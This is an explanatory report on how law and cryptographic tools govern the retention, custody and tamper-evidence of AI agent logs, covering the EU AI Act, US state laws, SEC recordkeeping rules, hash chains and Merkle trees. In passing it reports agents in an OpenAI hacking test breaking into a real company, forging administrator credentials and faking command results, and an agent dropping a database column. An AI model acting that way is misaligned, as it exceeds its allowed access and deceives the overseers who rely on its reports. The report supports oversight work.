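No EU or US law specifies both what AI agents in general must log and who takes charge of the logs after an incident, as aviation rules do for flight recorders. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs from December 2027, but only for systems it treats as high-risk. US state laws on the most capable models mainly cover safety documents and incident reports. The online shop's coding agent would fall outside nearly all of these rules.

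### Which systems need a log

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems. *Article 12* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that edits a shop's live database would not, even though it can quickly do a lot of damage.

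The same product can move into the high-risk group. If the shop used its general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the shop could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the original developer would then have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the developer's terms of use may be enough to avoid this duty.

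Article 12 is vague about what the log should contain. It requires the log to record events that help identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its daily operation. It does not mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning traces. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, has a minimum list: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

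A regulator could reasonably insist on records of tool calls and their results, because it is hard to see how anyone could trace an agent's risky behaviour without them. The case for keeping reasoning traces is weaker, because a developer could argue that a model's reasoning is not an event, or that a record of its actions is enough. Technical standards should settle such details, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules.

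*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors would not be enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over responsibility or from ineffective human oversight. For example, a hiring agent's log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not whether she had read the application. The criticism is fair, but the Act does not clearly require even the simpler log.

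### Six months, for logs the company controls

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. Six months is about six times the usual 30-day retention period at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it may still be too short when harm isn't noticed quickly.

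Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their own control. If a software firm builds a hiring agent on OpenAI's API and sells it to an employer, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer, and each must keep the logs it holds. OpenAI supplies the model but is not the provider of the hiring system, so Article 19 does not apply to its copy of the logs. If OpenAI has the only readable reasoning trace, it could delete the trace after 30 days without breaking the six-month rule.

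The Act requires the firm to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the firm could ask OpenAI for longer retention in that agreement. A large bank might get longer retention, but a small software firm would probably have to accept standard terms. If OpenAI sold the hiring agent itself, OpenAI would be the provider, and the argument for keeping the trace would be much stronger.

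Article 21 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority see a provider's logs if it gives reasons for its request. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. A rejected job applicant has no right to see the logs, but under Article 86 she can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. The explanation's reliability depends on how well the employer understands what the agent did.

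These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus entered into force on July 27.

Even then, many systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company first sells a hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged version without the required logs. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make these older systems comply. The exemption may not last long for agents, since developers change them often, but a company could dispute whether a new model or tool is a significant change.

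### What a company must do after a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if it follows up with a complete one.

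The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

The deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they give companies no reason to search old logs. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had nothing to report about its January break-in until August.

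After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This protects some evidence, but the rule covers only alterations made as part of an investigation. A company that wiped a machine to shut out an intruder, as OpenAI did in July, could say that it was containing an attack rather than investigating. Article 73 does not separately require anyone to stop deleting logs.

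Authorities must act within seven days of receiving a report. They can, for example, order a product recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Seven days is quick for a regulator, but OpenAI finished much of its destructive clean-up within two days.

### Orders to retain data, and who may read it

The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, a power similar to a legal hold. The office can order a company to retain all data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. It can also demand access to AI systems, inspect premises in the EU, and copy records. The power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, and AI built into very large online platforms. The office also receives the serious-incident reports for high-risk systems in this group.

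The AI Office could issue an order within days of an incident, because it does not have to wait for a formal investigation. If the company disobeys, it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover to force it to submit to an investigation or inspection.

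But the order has to serve to check compliance with obligations under the Act. If Claude Code deleted the shop's addresses, there might be no relevant obligation, because a coding agent is not high-risk. An order also can't recover a transcript that the company deleted before anyone knew there was a problem.

Article 78 limits what authorities can do with the evidence they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of legal proceedings. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. It must publish its decisions against companies, including any fines, while respecting confidential information.

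These rules should make companies more willing to hand over raw logs. They also mean that the victim of an attack has no right to read the transcripts an authority holds. The AI Act does not require a public report like those published after plane crashes.

### Military, national security and research use

Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether a public body or a private company does the work (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). If a European army used Claude on a contractor's platform to choose targets, neither the army nor the contractor would have to keep logs under the Act. If that country's defence ministry used an agent to rank applicants for civilian jobs, the high-risk rules would apply to that use.

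Two other exclusions, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, concern research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

These exclusions exist because a university group that trains a small experimental model should not need the paperwork of a medical-device maker. But all the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during tests or training, where these exclusions matter most.

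### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on. They have applied since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must track, document and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists specific steps for meeting such duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

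The Code's deadlines for a first incident report run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of serious incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | Within 5 days |
| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

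The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It should describe the chain of events, the model's harmful outputs, and the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed to them. It must keep the information it gathers for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later.

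This duty comes closer to requiring an action log than anything else in the EU's rules for models, but it covers only information gathered about a known incident. A developer could arguably satisfy it with a good summary and a few excerpts. The developer does not have to keep transcripts of runs in which nobody has yet noticed anything wrong.

Developers must keep safety documents, including descriptions of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards, for a separate period of ten years from the model's release. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Random samples are useful for checking whether a company has described an evaluation fairly, but much less useful for finding a rare break-in.

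### Would EU law have protected the Hugging Face records?

The attack took place in July 2026, well before the high-risk rules begin. Even if they had already applied, OpenAI would not have had to keep the transcripts for six months, because a hacking test isn't one of the uses in Annex III. Any duty to keep them would have to come from the rules on general-purpose models.

OpenAI has a good argument that these rules did not cover the internal research model most of the agents ran on. It was still testing the model and had not released it, which seems to fit the exclusion in Article 2(8). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to Springlex's unofficial copy, *Article 3 Definitions*.

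In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, examines the arguments that the Act does cover internal use, but considers the question open. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It covers foreign companies as well as European ones, and its definition of an AI system does not require users to be outside the company. On this reading, a developer whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased agent in their daily work has put it into service.

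Pistillo then tries to reconcile this reading with the exclusions. The Act would cover internal use unless the company had developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research, but it would not cover testing before internal use. OpenAI would still have the better case that the ExploitGym runs fall outside the Act, because they were tests. That could change if its staff in the EU were already using the research model for other work. OpenAI has said that it stopped all use of the model after the attack, but it has not said what the model was being used for or where.

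The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator might also argue that this was such testing because the agents attacked a real company. That argument is weak because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a closed environment. A company that knowingly sends an agent to live websites would have a weaker claim to the exclusion.

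The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 provide a stronger argument, because they treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, whether or not the model is already on the market. Article 55 and the Code require developers to assess serious risks over that whole life, including before release. OpenAI might therefore owe the same duties for the research model as for a model it sells in the EU if it built both from the same training run, but whether it did is not public.

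The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI can't easily call it a prototype. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI would have had to report a serious cyberattack involving Sol within five days of learning about it. OpenAI discovered its role on July 20, so the report would have been due by July 25. It would then have to keep the information it gathered for five years.

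This might also indirectly protect some of the research model's transcripts, because nobody could explain what the Sol agents did without knowing what the others had told them. But the duty would still cover only relevant information, and OpenAI, whose first selection for METR was badly incomplete, would be the first to decide what was relevant.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a developer that refuses. But OpenAI could argue that the Act does not apply to the research model, and the two sides might spend years in court while the ordinary retention period ran out. Inspectors could not collect the files themselves, because their right of entry under the Omnibus covers only premises in the EU.

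EU law therefore probably did not require OpenAI to keep the full set of transcripts. The law gave the AI Office a reasonable claim to information about Sol and a doubtful claim to the rest. Supporters of the research exclusion could point out that OpenAI kept the records anyway and let outsiders read them, but it did so voluntarily and on its own terms.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report on new models before release. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 mentions internal models directly, and Pistillo points out that the framework has to cover catastrophic risk from the developer's own internal use. Developers must also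 send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

SB 53 does not set a retention period for action logs. If a developer removes passages from a safety document it has to publish, it must describe and justify the removals as far as it can, and keep the complete text for five years. A similar rule would be useful for transcripts.

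Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public has no right to see the report under the state's public records law.

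The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified as a reportable incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Some agents did fake their command results, and the exception for tests may not apply because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that small fakes in a benchmark are weak evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. If this category did apply, a report was due by August 4, but it did not have to include any transcripts.

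New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as they offered the model, plus five years. Later amendments replaced much of the act's text with wording close to California's. Even under the original version, a company could have described a test well enough for an outsider to repeat it without keeping the transcript of every run.

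As amended, the act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Filing a report does not itself preserve the developer's logs, but the short deadline helps to preserve evidence if the office quickly asks the developer to save them.

Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 laws on outside auditors will improve oversight only if they make companies keep transcripts until someone can read them. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who visits once a year will find about one month's worth. She can check that the company has a safety procedure and that its staff say they follow it, but she can't check what its agents did in the other eleven months.

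### Hiring records and the White House accord

The strongest US retention rule for some agents comes from employment law. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the data that goes into a hiring decision and the data that results from it. An employer whose agent ranks applicants would have to keep the applications, the rankings and probably much of the transcript, but not a reasoning trace the employer never received. Some industries, such as securities brokerage, have their own record-keeping rules, but none of these covers agents in general.

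At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and they promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could decide that good internal controls include keeping transcripts, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so no regulator or victim can use it to demand them.

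The table sets out the main rules. The EU fines are maximums, and smaller companies can face lower ones.

| Rule and start date | Record covered | Period | Custodian | Who has access | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19; December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | Provider, for logs it controls | Authorities, on a reasoned request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
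| AI Act, Article 26; same dates | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | Deployer, for logs it controls | Authorities | Same |
| AI Office retention order; August 2, 2026 | Data needed to assess compliance | Set by the AI Office | Mainly companies that build systems on their own models | AI Office | Same |
| Code of Practice, incidents; August 2, 2025, enforceable a year later | Information gathered about serious incidents | At least 5 years | Developers that signed | AI Office | Same, for breaking the underlying duty in the Act |
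| Code of Practice, safety documents; same dates | Model design, evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years from release | Developers that signed | AI Office, on request | Same |
| California SB 53; January 1, 2026 | Safety documents and incident reports, not action logs | 5 years for the unredacted text of published documents | Frontier developers | Public for published documents; state office for incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
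| New York RAISE Act; January 1, 2027 | Safety documents and incident reports | None for action logs | Large frontier developers | Public for published documents; state office for incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| California employment rules; October 1, 2025 | Data from automated hiring and other employment decisions | 4 years | Employer | State civil rights agency; parties to a lawsuit | Depends on the case |
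| White House accord; September 29, 2026 | No legally required record | None enforceable | Companies that signed | No legal right of access | None |

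## Making altered or missing log entries detectable

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US state laws on frontier models specify how companies should prove that nobody has changed a log since the system wrote it. In an ordinary text log, a custodian can delete a line or reword a tool call, and an investigator may never notice. A tamper-evident log lets investigators detect such changes with a simple calculation. The method is decades old and requires few resources, but it protects only what was logged.

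### Hash functions and hash chains

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

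Nobody can work out a file from its hash except by guessing the file and checking. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who keeps only a file's 32-byte SHA-256 hash can therefore check years later whether the file has changed, whatever its size.

In a hash chain, the program that writes the log calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The table shows a three-entry log for the online shop's agent, with invented, shortened hashes.

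| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 Agent reads the orders table | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:04 Agent drops the address column | 7c1e | b83a |
| 3 | 10:05 Agent reports that the job is done | b83a | 19f4 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to "Agent adds an index". Its hash becomes e60d, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b83a, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the forger has to put e60d into entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3 from 19f4 to, say, 52c7. In a longer log, the forger would also have to recalculate the hash of every later entry, but a computer can do that in moments.

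The chain is then consistent again. The only sign of the forgery is that the log ends in 52c7 instead of 19f4, and only someone who kept the old hash can see that. An owner who holds the only copy of the latest hash can therefore rewrite the whole log without anyone noticing. A hash chain protects against a dishonest owner only if someone else regularly receives the latest hash.

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey later used hashes to protect a log's older entries when an attacker takes over the machine that holds it. The largest system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

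### Proving that one entry belongs to a log

Checking a single entry against a chain's latest hash requires going through every later entry, which is slow and may reveal private data. With a Merkle tree, a reviewer can check an entry without going through all the later ones.

For a log with eight entries, the recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four new hashes. It hashes those four in pairs to get two, and hashes the two together to get one, called the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

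Suppose an investigator already has the root, and the shop wants to show her entry 3 without revealing the rest. It sends her the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If she ends up with the root, entry 3 was in the log when the shop calculated the root, and nobody has changed it since.

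Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A proof with 29 hashes is enough for about 537 million entries. If Anthropic had put the 481 million transcripts it searched into one tree, it could have used a 928-byte proof to show that any one of them was in the tree. Real designs may need larger proofs. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs 3 kilobytes for 80 million events.

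### Committing to a log now and disclosing it later

With a Merkle root, a developer can commit to the contents of a log long before showing them to anyone. At the end of each day, it could calculate the root of that day's transcripts and send the 32 bytes to an auditor or regulator, who learns nothing about the contents. If investigators look into an incident six months later, they can check the transcripts they receive against the root, and the check will fail if the developer has since changed even one word.

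If the developer also committed to the number of transcripts, investigators could ask for one chosen at random, such as number 40,112, and the developer could not substitute a more flattering one. A daily commitment would not have identified the transcripts missing from OpenAI's first selection for METR, but it would have let the investigators draw their own sample from a fixed set.

The developer has to make the commitment before anyone has a reason to alter the log. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, a week after agents had forged administrator credentials for the server. A hash of that copy could show that nobody changed the copy after July 20, but not what happened to the board during the week before.

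If an entry contains only a short word such as "approved", an outsider can discover this by hashing the word and comparing the result with the entry's hash. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to each entry before hashing it, and to reveal the string along with the entry.

Several kinds of outsider could hold the root. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare public blockchains, public logs like those for web certificates, and time-stamping services, which sign a hash together with the date. They prefer a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, because two companies in a dispute may never have agreed on a service they both trust. They estimate that recording the roots for 100,000 agent actions, with one root for every 100 actions, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

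The paper does not test the alternatives side by side, and it acknowledges that a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. A developer and its regulator would be in that position, and a daily email with the root might be enough for them.

Everyone has to compare logs against the same root, whoever holds it. Otherwise, a company could keep two versions of a log, each with an intact chain, and show one to the regulator and the other to a court. In ten such simulated cases, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected none using only the chain and the tree, but detected all ten when the roots were published on a blockchain.

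### Erasing private data without breaking the log

The shop's customers may have a legal right to have their addresses erased, but deleting an entry from a chain looks just like tampering. The recorder can avoid this problem by encrypting each entry with a separate key and storing the keys somewhere else. To erase an entry, the company destroys its key. This makes the text permanently unreadable but leaves the hashes in the chain unchanged, so the chain still passes every check.

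*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do. The system also deletes an entry's encrypted text once its retention period ends, but keeps the entry's hash and the decision to allow or refuse the action. It records the deletion as a new entry, so an auditor can see that the company erased something but can't read what it was.

Companies have to manage the keys carefully for this to work. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a master key generates a key for each batch of entries, and each batch key generates a key for each entry. A company can therefore give an auditor the keys to just three entries out of a thousand. But if the company destroys the key to one entry and keeps the batch key, it can generate the entry's key again. It therefore has to find another way to secure the entries it wants to keep, then destroy the batch key and any backup copies of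 the keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying the keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy, and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

Erasure is harder in agent logs because a single tool result can contain many people's data. When the shop's agent read the orders table, one result may have included thousands of addresses. If one key protects the whole result, deleting that key at one customer's request would make all of it unreadable, including the evidence of what the agent read before it dropped the column. To avoid this, the recorder would have to encrypt each customer's row separately, which is possible for a database table but hard for free text.

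Separate keys would also let an outside organization store a log that it can't read. That would reduce the privacy risk of a second copy, but whoever holds the keys could make the log unreadable by deleting them. A legal hold would therefore have to cover the keys as well as the log.

### What a tamper-evident agent log costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their recorder's overhead on simulated sequences of up to 10,000 tool calls. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. The full system, with the chain, the tree and the blockchain signature, took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. The increase over plain logging is therefore about 27 microseconds. The paper's summary says the system "adds" about 48 microseconds, but that is the total.

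Roughly one event in 100 took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to sign the root at the end of each batch. For a run of 2,000 actions, about as long as the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, the protection would add less than a second and about half a megabyte. Runs of that kind last many hours, so this overhead is not a serious objection. The team also replayed five real runs of a coding agent and found an even smaller delay, though these runs contained only 38 events in total.

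In one test, a 10,000-event log was tampered with in ten places. The hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding a Merkle tree made both detectable.

The design deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that reasoning differs between models and may contain private or proprietary material, and that the developer may forbid customers to log it. These reasons are understandable, but as a result the system protects the record of what an agent did and not the best evidence of why. A developer could still include a hash of the reasoning trace, which would reveal nothing until the developer disclosed the trace.

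### A proposed format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such logs. It is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the publisher of many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard. The first version appeared in March 2026. The second appeared on August 19 and expires on February 19, 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

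Every entry would include the time, the agent's identity and version, a session identifier, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry. The investigator of the shop's accident would need a shared session identifier to match records from several organizations. Sharif also recommends that each session end with a closing entry, which would have let METR tell which of OpenAI's transcripts had ended too early.

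The August version adds a field that shows whether the recorder wrote an entry before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, the recorder would have to write the entry before the agent changes anything outside itself, such as a database. If the agent then crashed the machine, there would still be a record of what it was about to do.

The draft protects privacy by storing hashes in place of the text. In the first version, an entry for a tool call has to name the tool but needs only a hash of the instructions the agent gave it. From such a log, the shop could learn that its agent had used the database tool at 10:04, but not that it had dropped a column. Somebody would still have to keep the actual text, which could then be checked against the hash to see whether it was genuine. The draft is out of date on the law. Its August version gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging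 rules for high-risk systems, but the EU had already postponed them.

Other proposals are further along. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an IETF working group has taken up a draft on managing agent identities that requires audit records to be tamper-evident. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, has reached its final draft. Neither creates a legal duty by itself.

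### Events that nobody wrote down

An intact chain shows only that the entries in it have not changed. Zhao gives the example of a firm whose agent sends documents by email. The agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the extra email by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao also proves that if the agent's operator can leave out an action, the remaining log looks exactly the same as if the action had never happened, so no test of that log alone can distinguish the two cases.

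OpenAI lost log entries by accident. According to an incident report by OpenAI (2026), engineers split one of its services into several smaller ones in November 2025 and did not set a configuration value correctly on one of them, which then stopped sending its events to customers' audit logs. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of events. It learned of the problem from a customer's report on February 19, 2026, about three months later, and fixed it within two and a half hours.

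The missing events were administrative, such as creating API keys and removing users, and the list of them does not include agent transcripts. OpenAI rebuilt part of the record from other databases but could not recover who had made each change, which was probably the most important detail for a customer investigating a stolen key.

The events never reached the log, so a hash chain would not have helped. Numbering events at their source can reveal a gap when some go missing, but there is no gap if a service never sends a certain type of event. OpenAI has since added alarms for unexpected drops in each type of event and is adding a second record of who makes each change.

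Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar gap in the records of its own actions. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, from the security training company Pistachio, reports that in July 2025 a Pistachio employee noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without logging the access. This could happen by chance, and a user could also cause it deliberately. Another researcher had reported the problem to Microsoft a year earlier.

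Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and promised a full fix by August 17, but told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the problem a little more narrowly, as a gap in what the logged events contained. In either case, a customer who later checked whether a departing employee had used Copilot to read confidential files could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the employee hadn't. A customer who doesn't know about the gap has no reason to look for other evidence.

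### False entries and a second record

A chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it, so it would not have exposed the faked command results in OpenAI's July transcripts. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's scaffolding and making the scaffolding falsify its own log in 28 runs. The scaffolding left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other half, and the chain passed its check every time.

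They also examined 16 widely available programs for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program. One of them, SWE-agent, left gaps in its logs even when no one had tampered with them. When the model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the logs showed no sign of it.

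Careful reading was not a good substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. One model detected 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the intact logs. Another detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the intact logs. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the altered copies.

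The proposed remedy is to record the run twice. A separate program, which the scaffolding can't alter, logs everything that passes between the scaffolding and the model, as well as every program that starts and every file that changes. A simple comparison of the two records then shows what is missing from either one. With rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about fabricated entries in 84 intact logs. The second record was between 1.08 and 2.78 times the size of the first, which is manageable for text. The tests used runs of at most seven minutes, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work for agents that run for days.

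The second program also caught a kind of deception that is harder to detect. In 11 runs, the scaffolding changed a failed test result into a successful one before it reached either the model or the record of the model's traffic, so that record also contained the false result. The separate log of programs showed the failure in all 11 cases.

Dai and colleagues assume that whoever operates the second program is honest. To check this, they obtained the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched. The shop could likewise use its developer's copy to show that nobody had edited the transcript on the engineer's laptop, if somebody compared the two before the developer deleted its copy. Under a zero data retention contract, the developer would have no copy to compare. When a developer tests its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, it holds both records, so an outsider still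 has to trust it.

Finally, a company can withhold an entire log. Outsiders may not know that the log exists unless the company sent someone its hash. Once it has sent a hash, it can't later deny having had a log, much as Tesla could not maintain that it had never received the crash data once the car's computer showed the confirmation. But nobody can reconstruct a log from its hash, so the company can still hide the contents by destroying the log or refusing to hand it over, and only the law can penalize it for doing so.

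### How US brokers have to keep their records

US law already deals with altered and missing records in the securities industry. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep many business records for three or six years. These records include employees' messages about the firm's business.

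According to FINRA (2022), the industry's self-regulatory body, a firm that kept these records electronically had for a long time been required to use write-once storage, on which nobody can change or erase a file. Since 2023, firms have also been allowed to use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete audit trail of every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and if they can recreate the original record. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that this lets many firms use the systems they already have for their daily business.

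The rule also requires that either an outside company or a named senior executive be able to retrieve the records independently and promise in writing to provide them to regulators. The firm must hand over records in a format that common software can read. A cloud company that stores the records must also promise not to obstruct regulators. It can use a simplified promise only if the firm can reach its records without the cloud company's help, and the SEC specifically excludes cases where the cloud company has to decrypt them first. The shop's encrypted reasoning traces would fail that test because only the developer can read them.

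The rule is weaker in one respect than a hash chain with an outside witness, because a firm's own administrators run the audit trail and the rule does not require them to send a hash to anyone. But unlike a hash chain, the rule gives a regulator the right to see the records and a person to hold responsible.

Regulators have enforced the rule with large fines. In 2016, FINRA fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that people could alter. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business on personal phones and the firm had not kept the messages. In September 2022, 16 more financial firms agreed to pay over $1.1 billion in total for similar failures.

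Failing to keep the messages was itself the violation, so the SEC did not have to prove that the missing ones concealed any wrongdoing. But the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to prove bad faith to obtain serious sanctions. A firm subject to Rule 17a-4 therefore can't benefit as easily when a damaging record disappears.

These cases also confirm the main technical limit, since write-once storage could not have preserved messages that never entered the firms' archives. In the J.P. Morgan case, SEC staff learned of some of the messages because other people in the same conversations had kept copies.

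The rule may soon change. The SEC's July 2026 agenda includes recordkeeping reform for broker-dealers, and most of its planned measures are deregulatory, according to Mondaq's *SEC Watch* (2026). The current rule would probably cover messages that a brokerage's AI agent sends to clients. It is less clear whether the firm would also have to keep the tool calls and reasoning behind them.

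## Which retention and access rules would answer these pressures

A retention period protects evidence only if somebody notices the incident before the period ends, so known delays between incident and discovery provide a rough test of any proposed rule. The table applies three periods to six events from 2026: the 30 days common at OpenAI and Anthropic, the six months that EU law will require for high-risk systems, and two years. It assumes the custodian deletes each record as soon as the rule allows.

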